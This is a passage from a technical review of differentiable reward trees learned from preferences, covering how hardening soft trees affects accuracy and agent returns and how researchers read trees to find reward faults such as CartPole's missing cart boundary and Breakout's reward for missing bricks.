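Bewley and colleagues object that oblique rules are "far harder to interpret in high dimensions". They were writing about gradient-trained trees in general, not about Kalra and Brown's.

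Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, measured how widely such tests spread their weight. Yang's effective number of features is

1 / Σ ρⱼ²

where ρⱼ is feature j's share of the node's total absolute weight. A node with equal weights on ten features has an effective number of 10. In ordinary soft trees that classified digit images of 64 pixels, the average was 45. That supports Bewley and colleagues' description, but the number is less damaging for images than it sounds. A person can look at 64 weights as a picture and perhaps recognise the outline of a digit. Thirty weights on roll, thrust, altitude and closing speed form no picture.

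Yang also shows that the weights can be concentrated on fewer features. Adding a penalty for even weights cut the average number of effective features to 9 on the digits, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. On a dataset of wines with 13 features, it cut the average from 8.9 to 1.5, but accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%. In a small Pac-Man game with 14 inputs, a tree-shaped policy went from 9.5 effective features to 2.0 and cleared the map every time, though Yang ran the game only twice. Yang did not test whether people understood the new trees better.

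The two groups never tried their methods on the same task. Kalra and Brown's inputs were either images or, in CartPole, two numbers, so a node's whole behaviour can be plotted in two dimensions. An oblique tree would probably be hardest to read on the 30 flight features, and nobody seems to have trained a soft reward tree on them.

Marton and colleagues train axis-aligned trees by gradient descent. These would avoid oblique tests, but on images they would face the same problem with single pixels. Recent work on gradient-trained trees has mostly concerned policies. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, for example, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) train trees that choose several actions at once. Li (2025) built a tree-based reward model for language models, but grew the tree greedily on scores from a separate rating model. There seems to be no newer soft reward tree learned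 from preferences over trajectories.

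## Turning a soft tree into a hard one, and what is lost

A soft tree's reward combines the rewards of all its leaves. In the earlier example with leaf rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the soft reward of 0.94 depended on three tests and four leaves. Explaining it would require listing all four leaves with their probabilities. In a tree of depth 4, all 15 tests and 16 leaves affect every reward.

Hardening replaces the soft tree's average over leaves with the reward of a single leaf, which a person can find by following two tests at depth 2 or four at depth 4. But gradient descent fitted the average to the preference labels, not the hard reward, so hardening can undo some of what the tree learned. Training an agent on the soft reward avoids this loss, but then the hard tree that people read only approximates the reward the agent receives. Kalra and Brown trained agents on both soft and hard rewards.

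### Choosing one leaf

For a tree with interpolation leaves, Kalra and Brown's rule is to output the reward of the most probable leaf. A multi-class leaf holds probabilities for several preset values, so the hard reward is the most probable value in the most probable leaf. Choosing a single value can change the reward even when the routing is certain. For example, a leaf that gives 0 a probability of 0.4, and 2 and 3 a probability of 0.3 each, has a soft reward of 1.5 but a hard reward of 0.

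Taking the likelier branch at each test doesn't always lead to the most probable leaf. Suppose the probability of going left is 0.6 at the root, 0.55 at its left child and 0.9 at its right child. From left to right, the four leaves have probabilities of 0.33, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.04. Taking the likelier branch each time leads to the first leaf, but Kalra and Brown's rule selects the third, which is the most probable. The two procedures always agree if one leaf has a probability above 0.5, because every branch on the path to it must also have a probability above 0.5. Such a leaf is less common in deep trees.

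*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* uses the branch-by-branch procedure, which it calls freezing. Each soft test becomes a yes-or-no test with the same weights, so the result is an ordinary hard oblique tree.

### How large the error can be

Let P be the probability of the chosen leaf and v its reward. For interpolation leaves, the soft reward minus the hard reward is

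Σ Pₗ(vₗ − v)

where the sum runs over the other leaves. No difference between two leaf rewards can exceed the reward range, and the probabilities of the other leaves add up to 1 − P. Therefore

|soft reward − hard reward| ≤ (1 − P) × (R_max − R_min)

For multi-class leaves, the same argument works with P multiplied by the probability of the chosen value within its leaf.

The error in a trajectory's return is at most the sum of these limits over its steps. If the soft returns of two trajectories differ by more than the two trajectories' sums added together, hardening can't reverse their order.

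Deeper trees give weaker guarantees. If every test on the path gives its branch a probability of 0.9, the chosen leaf has probability 0.81 at depth 2 but only 0.66 at depth 4. To keep 0.81 at depth 4, each test would have to give its branch a probability of about 0.95.

The reward range and trajectory length also matter. With rewards from 0 to 3 and a leaf probability of 0.81, the limit is 0.57 per step. Two five-step trajectories are then safe if their soft returns differ by more than 5.7, out of a possible 15. With rewards from 0 to 9 and a leaf probability of 0.66, the limit is 3.1 per step, and two ten-step trajectories would need a difference of about 62, out of a possible 90.

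These limits describe the worst case. Errors in the same direction partly cancel when two trajectories are compared, so most comparisons keep their order even with much smaller gaps. Before training any agent, a researcher can also count how many labelled pairs reverse their order when the tree is hardened.

### How a preference flips

Take the tree with leaf rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 again, and two states, x and y.

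| State | Leaf 0 | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Soft reward | Hard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0 |
| y | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1 |

A trajectory with ten steps in x has a soft return of 9.4, and one with ten steps in y has 8.5, so the soft tree gives x a 0.71 probability of being preferred. Hardening changes the returns to 0 and 10, and the tree then predicts with near certainty that y is preferred. The summed error limits, 13.8 for x and 11.1 for y, allow this reversal because they are much larger than the soft gap of 0.9.

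Hardening can also erase a preference. Suppose a tree has one test, with a reward of 0 on the left and 1 on the right. It sends images of the digit 0 left with probability 0.9 and images of the digit 1 left with probability 0.6. Their soft rewards are 0.1 and 0.4, so ten images of a 1 beat ten images of a 0 with a predicted probability of 0.95. But the hard tree sends both digits left and gives both a reward of 0. The preference loss does little to prevent this, because the soft tree already predicts the preference well with both digits on the same side of the boundary.

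### Results on the digit grids

Kalra and Brown measured these effects on grids of handwritten digits, where an oracle labelled the comparisons. The table gives the share of held-out comparisons that each reward predicts correctly, and the return of agents trained on that reward as a percentage of the best possible return. The accuracy figures come from 25,000 pairs, and the returns are averages over 100 grids.

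| Digits and leaf type | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Return, soft | Return, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1, interpolation | not reported | not reported | 99.98% | 100% |
| 0–1, multi-class | not reported | not reported | 92.4% | 82.3% |
| 0–3, interpolation | 96.5% | 94.1% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| 0–3, multi-class | 77.6% | 77.1% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 0–9, interpolation | 90.8% | 81.8% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
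| 0–9, multi-class | 72.7% | 68.5% | 79.6% | 79.6% |

With interpolation leaves, hardening barely reduces accuracy for the digits 0 to 3. For the digits 0 to 9, it doubles the share of wrong predictions from 9% to 18%. Hardening may change more predictions than these figures suggest, since it can also correct errors and the table shows only the net effect.

The larger loss fits the argument about depth, because the tree for digits 0 to 9 is twice as deep. But the larger task also has more digits, a wider reward range and comparisons of ten steps instead of five. Kalra and Brown did not vary depth alone, so how much of the loss comes from depth is unknown.

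Agents lose less return than one might expect from the accuracy figures. On the grids with digits 0 to 9, agents using the hard reward get 92.9% of the best return, compared with 97.7% for those using a neural network. An agent mainly needs to know which parts of the grid are worth visiting, and it can often learn this from a reward that ranks many similar trajectories wrongly.

A reward tree can change little when it is made hard and still be a poor reward. Kalra and Brown point out that the multi-class tree for 0 to 3 loses almost nothing because its tests already have probabilities close to 0 or 1. But it performs far worse than the interpolation tree in both forms, because the hard tree closely matches a soft tree that was already unfaithful to the true reward.

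### CartPole, where the hard reward did better

In CartPole, the hard reward produced better agents on average. Kalra and Brown used multi-class leaves with values of 0 and 1, and labels from an oracle. They measured how many steps, out of 200, agents balanced the pole under the same starting conditions as in the training data. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few extreme runs have less influence on it.

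| Reward | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 190.9 | 28.1 | 200.0 |
| Hard tree | 200.0 | 0.0 | 200.0 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 59.0 | 179.5 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 0.0 | 200.0 |

The hard tree's advantage is weak evidence that hardening helps. Each reward had ten runs, and one run of about 109 steps would be enough to lower the soft tree's mean to 190.9. Kalra and Brown attribute the network's low mean to three runs in which the agent seemed to forget what it had learned.

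The task also suits a hard tree with values of 0 and 1, because the true reward is 1 while the cart and the pole stay within their limits and 0 otherwise. The same is true of the grid with only the digits 0 and 1, where the hardened interpolation tree reached 100% of the best return.

### Atari, where the results are noisy

The Atari experiments are the most demanding test of hardening. Kalra and Brown trained trees with and without the balance penalty on the 2019 preference dataset and compared them with T-REX, a convolutional neural network that learns its reward from the same dataset. Each cell gives the mean game score over ten training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

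| Reward | Breakout, mean | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, soft | 20.2 (34.4) | 12.8 | 237.2 (322.2) | 94.9 |
| No penalty, hard | 50.0 (105.3) | 16.6 | 189.4 (284.6) | 64.1 |
| Penalty, soft | 83.5 (130.9) | 29.3 | 39.9 (40.7) | 30.2 |
| Penalty, hard | 51.5 (100.6) | 15.0 | 107.6 (288.2) | 7.6 |
| T-REX | 58.3 (42.4) | 48.9 | 323.1 (335.9) | 254.9 |

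The best tree in each game uses the soft reward. Kalra and Brown conclude that hardening seems to hurt performance in complex tasks, and suggest that the hard reward may be too sparse. An agent learns little from a reward that rarely changes. The soft reward shifts slightly with every change in the routing probabilities, so it can guide the agent towards better states.

The table gives this explanation limited support. Hardening lowers the interquartile mean in three of the four comparisons, but it lowers the mean in only two. In Breakout without the penalty, hardening raises both measures. In Beam Rider with the penalty, the mean rises from 39.9 to 107.6 while the interquartile mean falls from 30.2 to 7.6, so a few successful runs must have raised the mean.

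The differences between the soft and hard means are also all less than one standard error, if the ten runs are treated as independent. In Breakout, the difference is about 30 without the penalty, with a standard error of about 35, and about 32 with the penalty, with a standard error of about 52. In Beam Rider, the difference is about 48 without the penalty, with a standard error of about 136, and about 68 with the penalty, with a standard error of about 92. The runs retrain only the agent, so they don't show how much the results would change with a newly trained tree.

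Hardening raised both averages in only one comparison, the Breakout tree without the penalty. That tree used only two of its four leaves, so its hard reward could take only two values. If sparsity were the cause of harm, hardening should do the most damage where the hard reward has the fewest values. Reversed preferences could also cause harm, since they would mislead the agent however often the reward changed. Distinguishing these two causes would require knowing how accurately the hard Atari rewards predict preferences, but Kalra and Brown report that accuracy only for the digit grids.

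Bewley and colleagues' hard reward trees guided agents well in the aircraft tasks. But those agents planned ahead with a model of the aircraft's movement, which helps when the reward stays the same for several steps. Kalra and Brown's Atari agents had no such model.

### Cutting each test to a single feature

After hardening, each input reaches a single leaf, but the tests are still oblique, meaning that each one combines several features. To get single-feature tests, a researcher can keep only the feature with the largest weight in each node. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) did this for trees that choose an agent's actions, in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. They set all the other weights to zero, divided the threshold by the remaining weight, and replaced the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test. Each leaf then output its most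 probable action.

For example, an aircraft passes the earlier oblique test if 0.7 × altitude − 0.2 × distance is below 30. Keeping only the altitude term gives a threshold of 30 / 0.7, or about 43. An aircraft at altitude 50 and distance 60 passes the original test, with a weighted sum of 23, but fails the new one, because dropping the distance term treats the distance as zero. If the average distance is 50, a threshold of (30 + 0.2 × 50) / 0.7, or about 57, would be better. Centring each feature on zero before training avoids this particular error.

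The largest weight may also belong to the wrong feature, because weights depend on units. If altitude were in centimetres rather than metres, its weight would be 100 times smaller for the same effect, and the cut would keep distance instead. Comparing weights therefore requires features on comparable scales.

Silva and colleagues tested the conversion on four tasks. They also tried rule lists, which are trees where one branch of every test leads straight to a leaf. The scores measure policies, not learned rewards, and higher is better.

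| Task | Soft tree | Cut tree | Soft rule list | Cut rule list | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |

The cut tree stays close to the soft tree in Cart Pole and wildfire tracking but fails in Lunar Lander. The rule list, the best soft model in the StarCraft II battle, loses nearly all of its score when cut. Even so, the cut trees do better in every task than an ordinary decision tree fitted to the best model's actions. Because the conversion changes the routing, the tests and the leaves together, it is unclear from the scores which change does the most damage.

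Silva and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict what a Cart Pole policy would do in five situations. Participants made their predictions faster with the cut tree and the cut rule list than with a simplified neural network, and rated both as easier to interpret. The study didn't include a soft tree, so it can't show how much the conversion improves readability.

### Training a hard tree from the start

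Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid conversion in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their method, SYMPOL, applies GradTree to policies, so the agent acts with a hard, axis-aligned tree throughout training. They compared SYMPOL with soft trees before and after converting those trees to hard ones, again on policies rather than rewards.

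| Task | Soft tree | Cut tree | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| Mountain Car | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |

Cutting the soft tree into a hard one greatly reduces its performance in CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum, while SYMPOL performs almost as well as the soft tree in all three. Marton and colleagues also compare each model's score during training with its score in final use, using Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation. It averages 3.13 for the cut trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. It is 0.31 for the network, which needs no conversion, so evaluation alone can produce a difference of that size.

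The CartPole result differs sharply from Silva and colleagues' score of 499.5. One likely reason is tree size. Silva and colleagues chose their best trees from models with 2 to 32 leaves, while Marton and colleagues used soft trees of depth 7, which have 128 leaves. A larger tree has more tests to harden, and an error near the root affects everything below it.

Direct training also has drawbacks. To keep it stable, SYMPOL collects up to 128 times as much experience between updates late in training as at the start. Direct training also can't remove the limits of a small axis-aligned tree, as SYMPOL's score in Lunar Lander shows. Panda and colleagues tested two other methods on that task, both using approximate gradients and trees of the same depth. The oblique trees scored 183.6 and the axis-aligned ones −85. Their own hard oblique trees, trained without that approximation, scored 252.5, slightly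 above a neural network's 245. Trees with hard routing can therefore perform well on that task, and restricting each split to a single feature may hurt performance more than hard routing does.

A hard tree can also have a formula in each leaf instead of a constant. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine settings, Panda and colleagues found that replacing constants with linear formulas raised one method's score from 131.9 to 267.9, though their trees were policies, not reward models. In a reward tree, such formulas could guide an agent by varying the reward within a leaf as well as between leaves, which would help if sparse rewards are the problem. However, each leaf would be harder to read.

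### Making a soft tree nearly hard during training

Annealing gradually sharpens the tests during training, so the tree is almost hard before conversion. The bridge-maintenance study does this by lowering a temperature, the inverse of the sharpness s. If a test has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, halving the temperature raises that probability to 0.988. Four such tests in a row then give the chosen leaf a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.66.

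The study tested annealing on an artificial classification problem with two features and a tree of 63 tests. The table gives accuracy on new data.

| Temperature during training | Soft tree | Hard tree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 throughout | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 throughout | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| 100 falling to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| 1 falling to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

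A tree that starts with sharp tests learns poorly because its gradients are unstable, while one whose tests stay soft performs considerably worse once hardened. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training avoids both problems. In the study's maintenance task, the annealed soft policy had an average cost of 1,577. After hardening and pruning from about a thousand tests to one, the cost was 1,594. The remaining test was readable, but it combined two features and so was not axis-aligned.

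Annealing would be easy to add to Kalra and Brown's method, which already has a sharpness setting. It should reduce reversed preferences, because the tree would learn from the labels with nearly hard tests. But it would do this by making the soft reward behave like a hard one, so it wouldn't help an agent that needs the gradual changes of a soft reward.

Yang's penalty prepares a tree for the other conversion, from tests on many features to tests on one. In ordinary soft trees for the wine data, the largest weight in a node averages 18% of the total, so keeping only that weight would discard 82%. With the penalty, the largest weight averages 78%. Yang keeps the tests soft and doesn't cut them to one feature, so how much performance the penalty would save is not yet known.

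Some trees also convert much better than others trained in the same way. Panda and colleagues report results for Adaptive Neural Trees, which use small neural networks as tests, as Kalra and Brown's Atari trees do. On a set of satellite images, hardening reduced average accuracy over ten runs from 88.2% to 83.7% and raised the standard deviation from 0.6 to 13.5 percentage points. Most trees may therefore have lost little accuracy while a few failed badly. A fair test of hardened rewards would need to repeat the training of both the tree and the agent.

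Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use the rules for growing regression trees to improve a hard policy tree step by step under any differentiable loss, an approach between greedy growth and gradient descent. The negative log-likelihood of preferences is differentiable in the rewards, so the approach might also work for reward trees. *DT-PBO* already fits hard trees directly to comparisons, but of single items. For preferences over trajectories, the greedily grown trees of Bewley and his co-authors seem to be the only ones that are hard from the start, and no published reward tree appears to use annealing or direct gradient training of hard tests.

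## What people have read off learned reward trees

People read a reward tree to learn what behaviour it rewards and whether that is the behaviour people intended. Even when a tree is small enough to fit on one page, a diagram of its tests doesn't show at a glance what an agent will do, so researchers have developed several ways to display reward trees. They have tried these tools on only a few trees, most of them learned from oracle labels.

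### Rules and rectangles

In an axis-aligned tree, the path to a leaf is a list of conditions. Conditions on the same feature can be combined, so "distance at least 1.16" and "distance below 5.84" become a single range. Each leaf therefore needs at most one range per feature, however deep the tree is, and the whole tree can be written as one rule per leaf.

If the tree tests only two features, each leaf is a rectangle on a plot of those features. Bewley and Lecue colour every rectangle by its reward and draw the agent's trajectories on top. In the maze task FoodLava, these plots make it easy to see when a high-reward leaf extends beyond the food.

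When a tree uses more than two features, its leaves can overlap on a two-dimensional plot. Bewley and Lecue then average the colours, weighting each leaf by its number of recorded steps. Suppose two leaves cover the same positions but different speeds, one with a reward of 1 and 30 steps, the other with a reward of −1 and 10 steps. The plot shows 0.5, which is not the reward of either leaf, so anyone who needs the exact reward has to go back to the tree's rules.

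The plots can also confirm that a tree is sensible. For the trees learned from the survey of 62 people, the Pendulum plot showed high reward where the pole was upright and turning slowly, and the LunarLander plot showed a column of high reward above the landing pad. In the driving task RoboCar, a tree grown online from oracle labels rewarded being near the goal and facing it. It treated left and right almost symmetrically. The RoboCar tree learned from the survey looked very different.

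### The car rewarded for facing away from its goal

The true reward in RoboCar falls with distance from the goal, adds 1 when the car is within a distance of 2 of the goal, and includes a small penalty for touching an obstacle. When agents were trained on the tree learned from the survey labels, they sometimes reached the goal, but at other times they did not move towards it and seemed only to keep their vertical position near 0.

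The tree's rules explain this behaviour. Bearing is the angle in radians between the car's heading and the direction of the goal, so it is 0 when the car faces the goal and 3.14 or −3.14 when the car faces directly away.

| Distance to goal | Vertical position | Bearing | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.16 | Any | Any | Highest |
| 1.16 to 5.84 | Any | Any | Smaller, positive |
| Above 5.84 | Outside −1.64 to 1.68 | Any | Negative |
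| Above 5.84 | Inside −1.64 to 1.68 | Outside −2.15 to 2.18 | Positive |
| Above 5.84 | Inside −1.64 to 1.68 | Inside −2.15 to 2.18 | Negative |

The two splits on distance are sensible, because they give the most reward at the goal and some reward near it. When the car is far away, the other splits penalise it for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and, inside the corridor, reward it for pointing more than about 120 degrees away from the goal.

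Bewley and Lecue trace the corridor to the car's starting position. Every episode started with the car at vertical position 0, facing right, while the goal's position was random. Goals on the right were easier to reach, so most of the successful recordings showed the car driving straight ahead and rarely leaving the corridor. Staying in the corridor therefore correlated with success, and the method rewarded it. They argue that these splits would not have appeared with a different starting position or a better balanced dataset.

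Facing away from the goal is rewarded because many successful cars first turned away to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck. This pattern affects the rewards because each trajectory's credit is shared equally among its steps. In an invented example, a successful trajectory has a score of 0.5 per step and, while far from the goal, spends 40 steps facing away and 20 facing towards it. An unsuccessful one has a score of −0.5 per step and spends 150 steps stuck against an obstacle, facing the goal. The leaf for facing away gets a reward of 0.5, and the leaf for facing the goal gets (20 × 0.5 − 150 × 0.5) / 170, or −0.38.

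The two bearing thresholds, −2.15 and 2.18, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, which suggests that they reflect a regularity in the task rather than chance. Another split, at −0.676, has no counterpart of opposite sign. Bewley and Lecue could not explain it but suspect a random imbalance in the data.

A test for contact with an obstacle would have separated the stuck cars from the others without penalising cars for facing the goal. The car's state included contact as a feature, but the algorithm did not use it. Bewley and Lecue suggest this may be because participants did not penalise collisions consistently enough.

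Bewley and Lecue diagnosed the fault after training five agents on this reward. The tree was finished before that training began, so someone could have spotted the reward for facing away without running an agent. They did not train a neural network on the survey labels, so it is unknown whether one would have learned the same fault.

### Following the agent from leaf to leaf

The rules show what the tree rewards, but not which of those rewards an agent will pursue. To find out, Bewley and Lecue counted the steps that one RoboCar agent spent in each leaf during each of its 1,000 training episodes. Multiplying each count by the leaf's reward gives that leaf's contribution to the agent's return. The usual learning curve shows only the sum of these contributions.

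By episode 50, the agent had learned to avoid the two leaves that penalised leaving the corridor. According to Bewley and Lecue, this early habit limited the agent's exploration, and it largely settled for the moderate rewards inside the corridor. Visits to the goal leaf rose slowly during the first half of training, peaked around episode 700 and then declined. The goal leaf had the highest reward in the tree, but the agent never consistently prioritised it. The wrong rewards therefore did harm partly because the agent could find them more easily than the goal reward.

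Bewley and Lecue also wrote "report cards" for single episodes, which describe in words the leaves an agent visited and the reward it received there. Episodes 950 and 975 were both in the top 10% by learned return, but their breakdowns by leaf showed that the first was a success and the second a failure. In episode 950, the car collected reward for getting close to the goal and reaching it. In episode 975, it stayed in one leaf throughout and drove straight ahead, although the goal was behind it.

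### The altitude rule in the Chase tree

The most detailed reading of an aircraft tree concerns Chase, in which a jet has to pursue another without flying too low. Bewley and colleagues chose the tree that produced the best agent among their ten repeats. It has 17 leaves, and they grew it online from oracle labels. The oracle's reward is

−(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

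where the line-of-sight error is the angle between the direction the jet is pointing and the direction of the other jet.

The tree uses all four of these features in broadly the right way. For example, a smaller line-of-sight error leads to leaves with higher reward. The tree also tests whether altitude is below 50, the oracle's own limit, and gives low reward to flights that go below it. This explains why agents trained on the tree rarely flew too low. An engineer could check such a rule against a written safety requirement, although some other faults in this tree were found only by comparing it with the oracle.

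The tree can also explain the reward for a single flight. In episode 191, one of the rare flights that broke the altitude limit, the 20 steps pass through only four leaves. Over the first 16 steps, the reward gradually rises as the distance to the other jet shrinks to between 43.3 and 73. It then drops sharply when the aircraft's altitude falls below 50. Bewley and colleagues print this explanation as a short text resembling a nested computer program, which shows the rules that apply at each step and their effect on the reward. The oracle's rescaled rewards for the flight follow a similar course.

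Bewley and colleagues know of no method that could extract such a compact explanation from a neural network. In their later paper, they suggest that a trainee pilot could use these explanations to understand the strengths and weaknesses of a flight. No pilot has tried them in the published work, and Bewley lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as remaining work.

### From a leaf back to its comparisons

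A rule shows that the tree gives low reward below altitude 50, but not why. Each leaf's reward is an average of trajectory scores, so an engineer can look for the reason by listing the trajectories that passed through the leaf, looking up their scores, and finding the comparisons those trajectories won or lost.

Bewley and colleagues did this for a leaf that covers flight below the altitude limit and contains 30 steps from four trajectories. Its reward is much lower than that of the neighbouring leaf above the limit. To explain the difference, they selected the comparisons between a trajectory that visited the low leaf and one that visited its neighbour. In all 49, the oracle preferred the trajectory that stayed out of the low leaf.

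Trajectories 43 and 56 had low scores, but the oracle still preferred them to trajectories 21 and 47, which had visited the low leaf. These comparisons are more informative than others because they suggest that even a mediocre flight beats one that goes too low, so a person checking the tree could start with them. Bewley and colleagues also point to trajectory 28, which beat two of the low flights, 18 and 48.

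Each new trajectory was compared with about five earlier ones and could be drawn for more comparisons later, so flights 18, 21, 47 and 48 should have taken part in about 58 comparisons. The 49 comparisons are therefore most of the evidence about these four flights. The leaf's reward is low because the flights lost nearly all of their comparisons.

The losses alone don't prove that altitude was the reason. All four flights came from the first quarter of training, when the agent was still learning, so they may have had other faults. Here the oracle's formula confirms the altitude explanation, because it subtracts 100 for every step below the limit. With human labels there would be no formula, so someone would have to watch the flights or ask the labeller.

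The Chase tree grew while the agent was learning, so this reading took place after training. It revealed no fault in the altitude rule. The neural networks for Chase, which learned from their own agents' flights, also led to good flying, but nobody has shown what altitude limit, if any, they learned.

### Reading a soft node

A soft tree can't be written out as simple rules, because each node sends every input both ways with some probability. Kalra and Brown instead use two main tools to show how each node routes its inputs.

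A node can be visualised as a heatmap of its routing probability. If the input has only two features, the heatmap can cover every combination of them and so describe the node completely. For images, Kalra and Brown start with a blank picture, switch each pixel on and off in turn, and colour it by how much the routing probability changes. In a node with a simple weighted sum, a larger weight always produces a larger change, so the heatmap is essentially a picture of the weights. In a node with a convolution, the effect of a pixel can depend on the pixels around it, so testing each one against a blank background may be misleading.

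The other tool is a synthetic trace, which sorts real states by their probability of going left at a node. A reader looks along the row of images for what changes from one end to the other. Traces work for any kind of node, but the reader has to guess which visual difference matters. They also depend on which states are in the collection, since a node may respond to a feature that none of those states contains.

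### A missing boundary in CartPole

Kalra and Brown used heatmaps to find a fault in the CartPole tree. The true reward in this task is 1 while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre of its track, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle-labelled recordings contained much more information about the pole than about the cart. They came from a random policy, under which the pole usually falls long before the cart nears the edge of its range. Kalra and Brown removed the signal that normally ends an episode when the pole or the cart exceeds its limit, so the recordings continued after the pole had fallen. By the time a cart left its range, the reward was usually already 0 because of the pole, so the labels rarely depended on the cart's position alone.

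The tree had three nodes and two inputs, the cart's position and the pole's angle, so three heatmaps showed all of its routing. Most of the routing depended on the angle, and small angles correctly led to a reward of 1. But no boundary corresponded to the cart's limit of 2.4 units, so the tree had learned to reward an upright pole anywhere on the track.

Agents trained on this reward still performed well from the usual starting positions, within 0.05 units of the centre. The pole's angle is a good enough guide there, because an agent that keeps the pole upright seldom reaches the edge. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program, because the learned reward is wrong but the error doesn't show in how agents perform under the training conditions.

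To expose the error, they moved the starting position to between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the centre, at the edge of the permitted range. The table gives the score out of 200 under the true reward, over ten runs.

| Reward used for training | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 8.8 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| Hard tree | 7.7 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Neural network | 20.7 | 39.2 | 8.8 |
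| True reward | 172.0 | 45.6 | 185.3 |

Agents with a learned reward could balance the pole but did not stay within the permitted range, while agents with the true reward usually did. The soft and hard trees did equally badly, so hardening was not the cause. The neural network, trained on the same comparisons, had the same problem. Its higher mean probably comes from one lucky run, since one score of about 130 and nine of about 8 would give almost exactly these figures.

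Kalra and Brown noticed the tree's missing boundary before training any agent, but found the network's fault only by running reinforcement learning. On their project page, they present finding faults before training as a reason to use reward trees as an "alignment debugger". CartPole is a weak test of this advantage, though. With only two inputs, anyone could plot the network's reward for every position and angle, and the missing boundary should be visible there too. The advantage would be clearer with more inputs, where a single plot can't show the whole reward.

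The test also wasn't blind, because Kalra and Brown knew the true reward and expected the recordings to be biased. They therefore knew which boundary to look for. Someone without that knowledge could read the same heatmaps correctly and see nothing wrong with a reward for keeping the pole upright.

### Four leaves of digits, then sixteen

In the digit grids, Kalra and Brown found the interpolation tree for the digits 0 to 3 easy to read. Its three nodes divide the digits as follows.

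| Node | Digits sent left | Digits sent right | What the heatmap shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 and 2 | 0 and 3 | Pixels in the lower centre, filled in a 1 or 2 but empty in a 0 or 3 |
| Left child | 1 | 2 | A vertical stroke for 1, upper and lower curves for 2 |
| Right child | One of 0 and 3 | The other | The middle point of a 3 and the left curve of a 0 |

The heatmap shows which pixels the root node responds to, and the traces show how it sorts real handwritten digits, including exceptions to this division. Digits with a vertical stroke tend to go left and rounded ones tend to go right, so some rounded 2s end up at the right child with the 0s and 3s.

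A reader can also see the fault in the version with multi-class leaves without training an agent. The most likely reward is 0 or 3 in every leaf, so the hard tree can never give a reward of 1 or 2. A neural network that learned from preferences in the same task reached 99.5% of the best possible return, so it evidently didn't have this fault.

Kalra and Brown found the 16-leaf tree for the digits 0 to 9 much harder to follow. Its root broadly separates digits with vertical strokes from digits with curves, but 2, 3, 5 and 8 appear on both sides, depending on the handwriting. Further down, the nodes on one side seem to respond to how far the vertical edges spread, and those on the other to the type of curve. They could see these trends but could not work out exactly how the tree routed each digit.

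The tree's soft output was still almost as good a reward as a neural network. Kalra and Brown identify no particular fault in either, but they had to train agents to establish the tree's success because the diagram was too complicated to check by eye. The 17-leaf Chase tree was readable because each of its tests names a feature and a threshold. The digit tree has only 16 leaves, but each test is a pattern of pixels that someone has to interpret.

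### Missing bricks and yellow flashes

The Atari trees have only three nodes, but their inputs are stacks of four video frames. Kalra and Brown used traces to read the trees because heatmaps had given mixed results in earlier work on Atari games. For each node, they showed the two states most and least likely to go left.

At the root of the Breakout tree, the state most likely to go left had many bricks missing, and the state least likely to go left had few missing. Kalra and Brown concluded that the tree rewarded missing bricks. They found no evidence that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what scores points. The tree they trained with the balance penalty showed a similar pattern.

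The two rewards are related but not the same. Suppose two players each hit ten bricks in 100 steps, one at the start and the other at the end. Their game scores are equal, but the first player earns more from a reward for missing bricks, because the bricks are missing for most of the episode. An agent that pursues this reward still has a reason to hit bricks, since they go missing only when the ball hits them. Kalra and Brown therefore regard it as another silent misalignment. They found it by reading the tree, and they do not establish whether T-REX, the neural network trained on the same data, also rewarded missing bricks.

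In Beam Rider, the root separates states where the player hits an enemy ship (left) from states where the player misses (right). The left child then gives a reward of 1 to states where a hit seems about to happen, but 0 to states where the hit has just occurred. States in the second group contain a yellow flash, which marks the enemy's destruction. Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. They infer that the tree had associated the flash with losing a life and so gave no reward for destroying a ship. The tree with the balance penalty had a similar fault.

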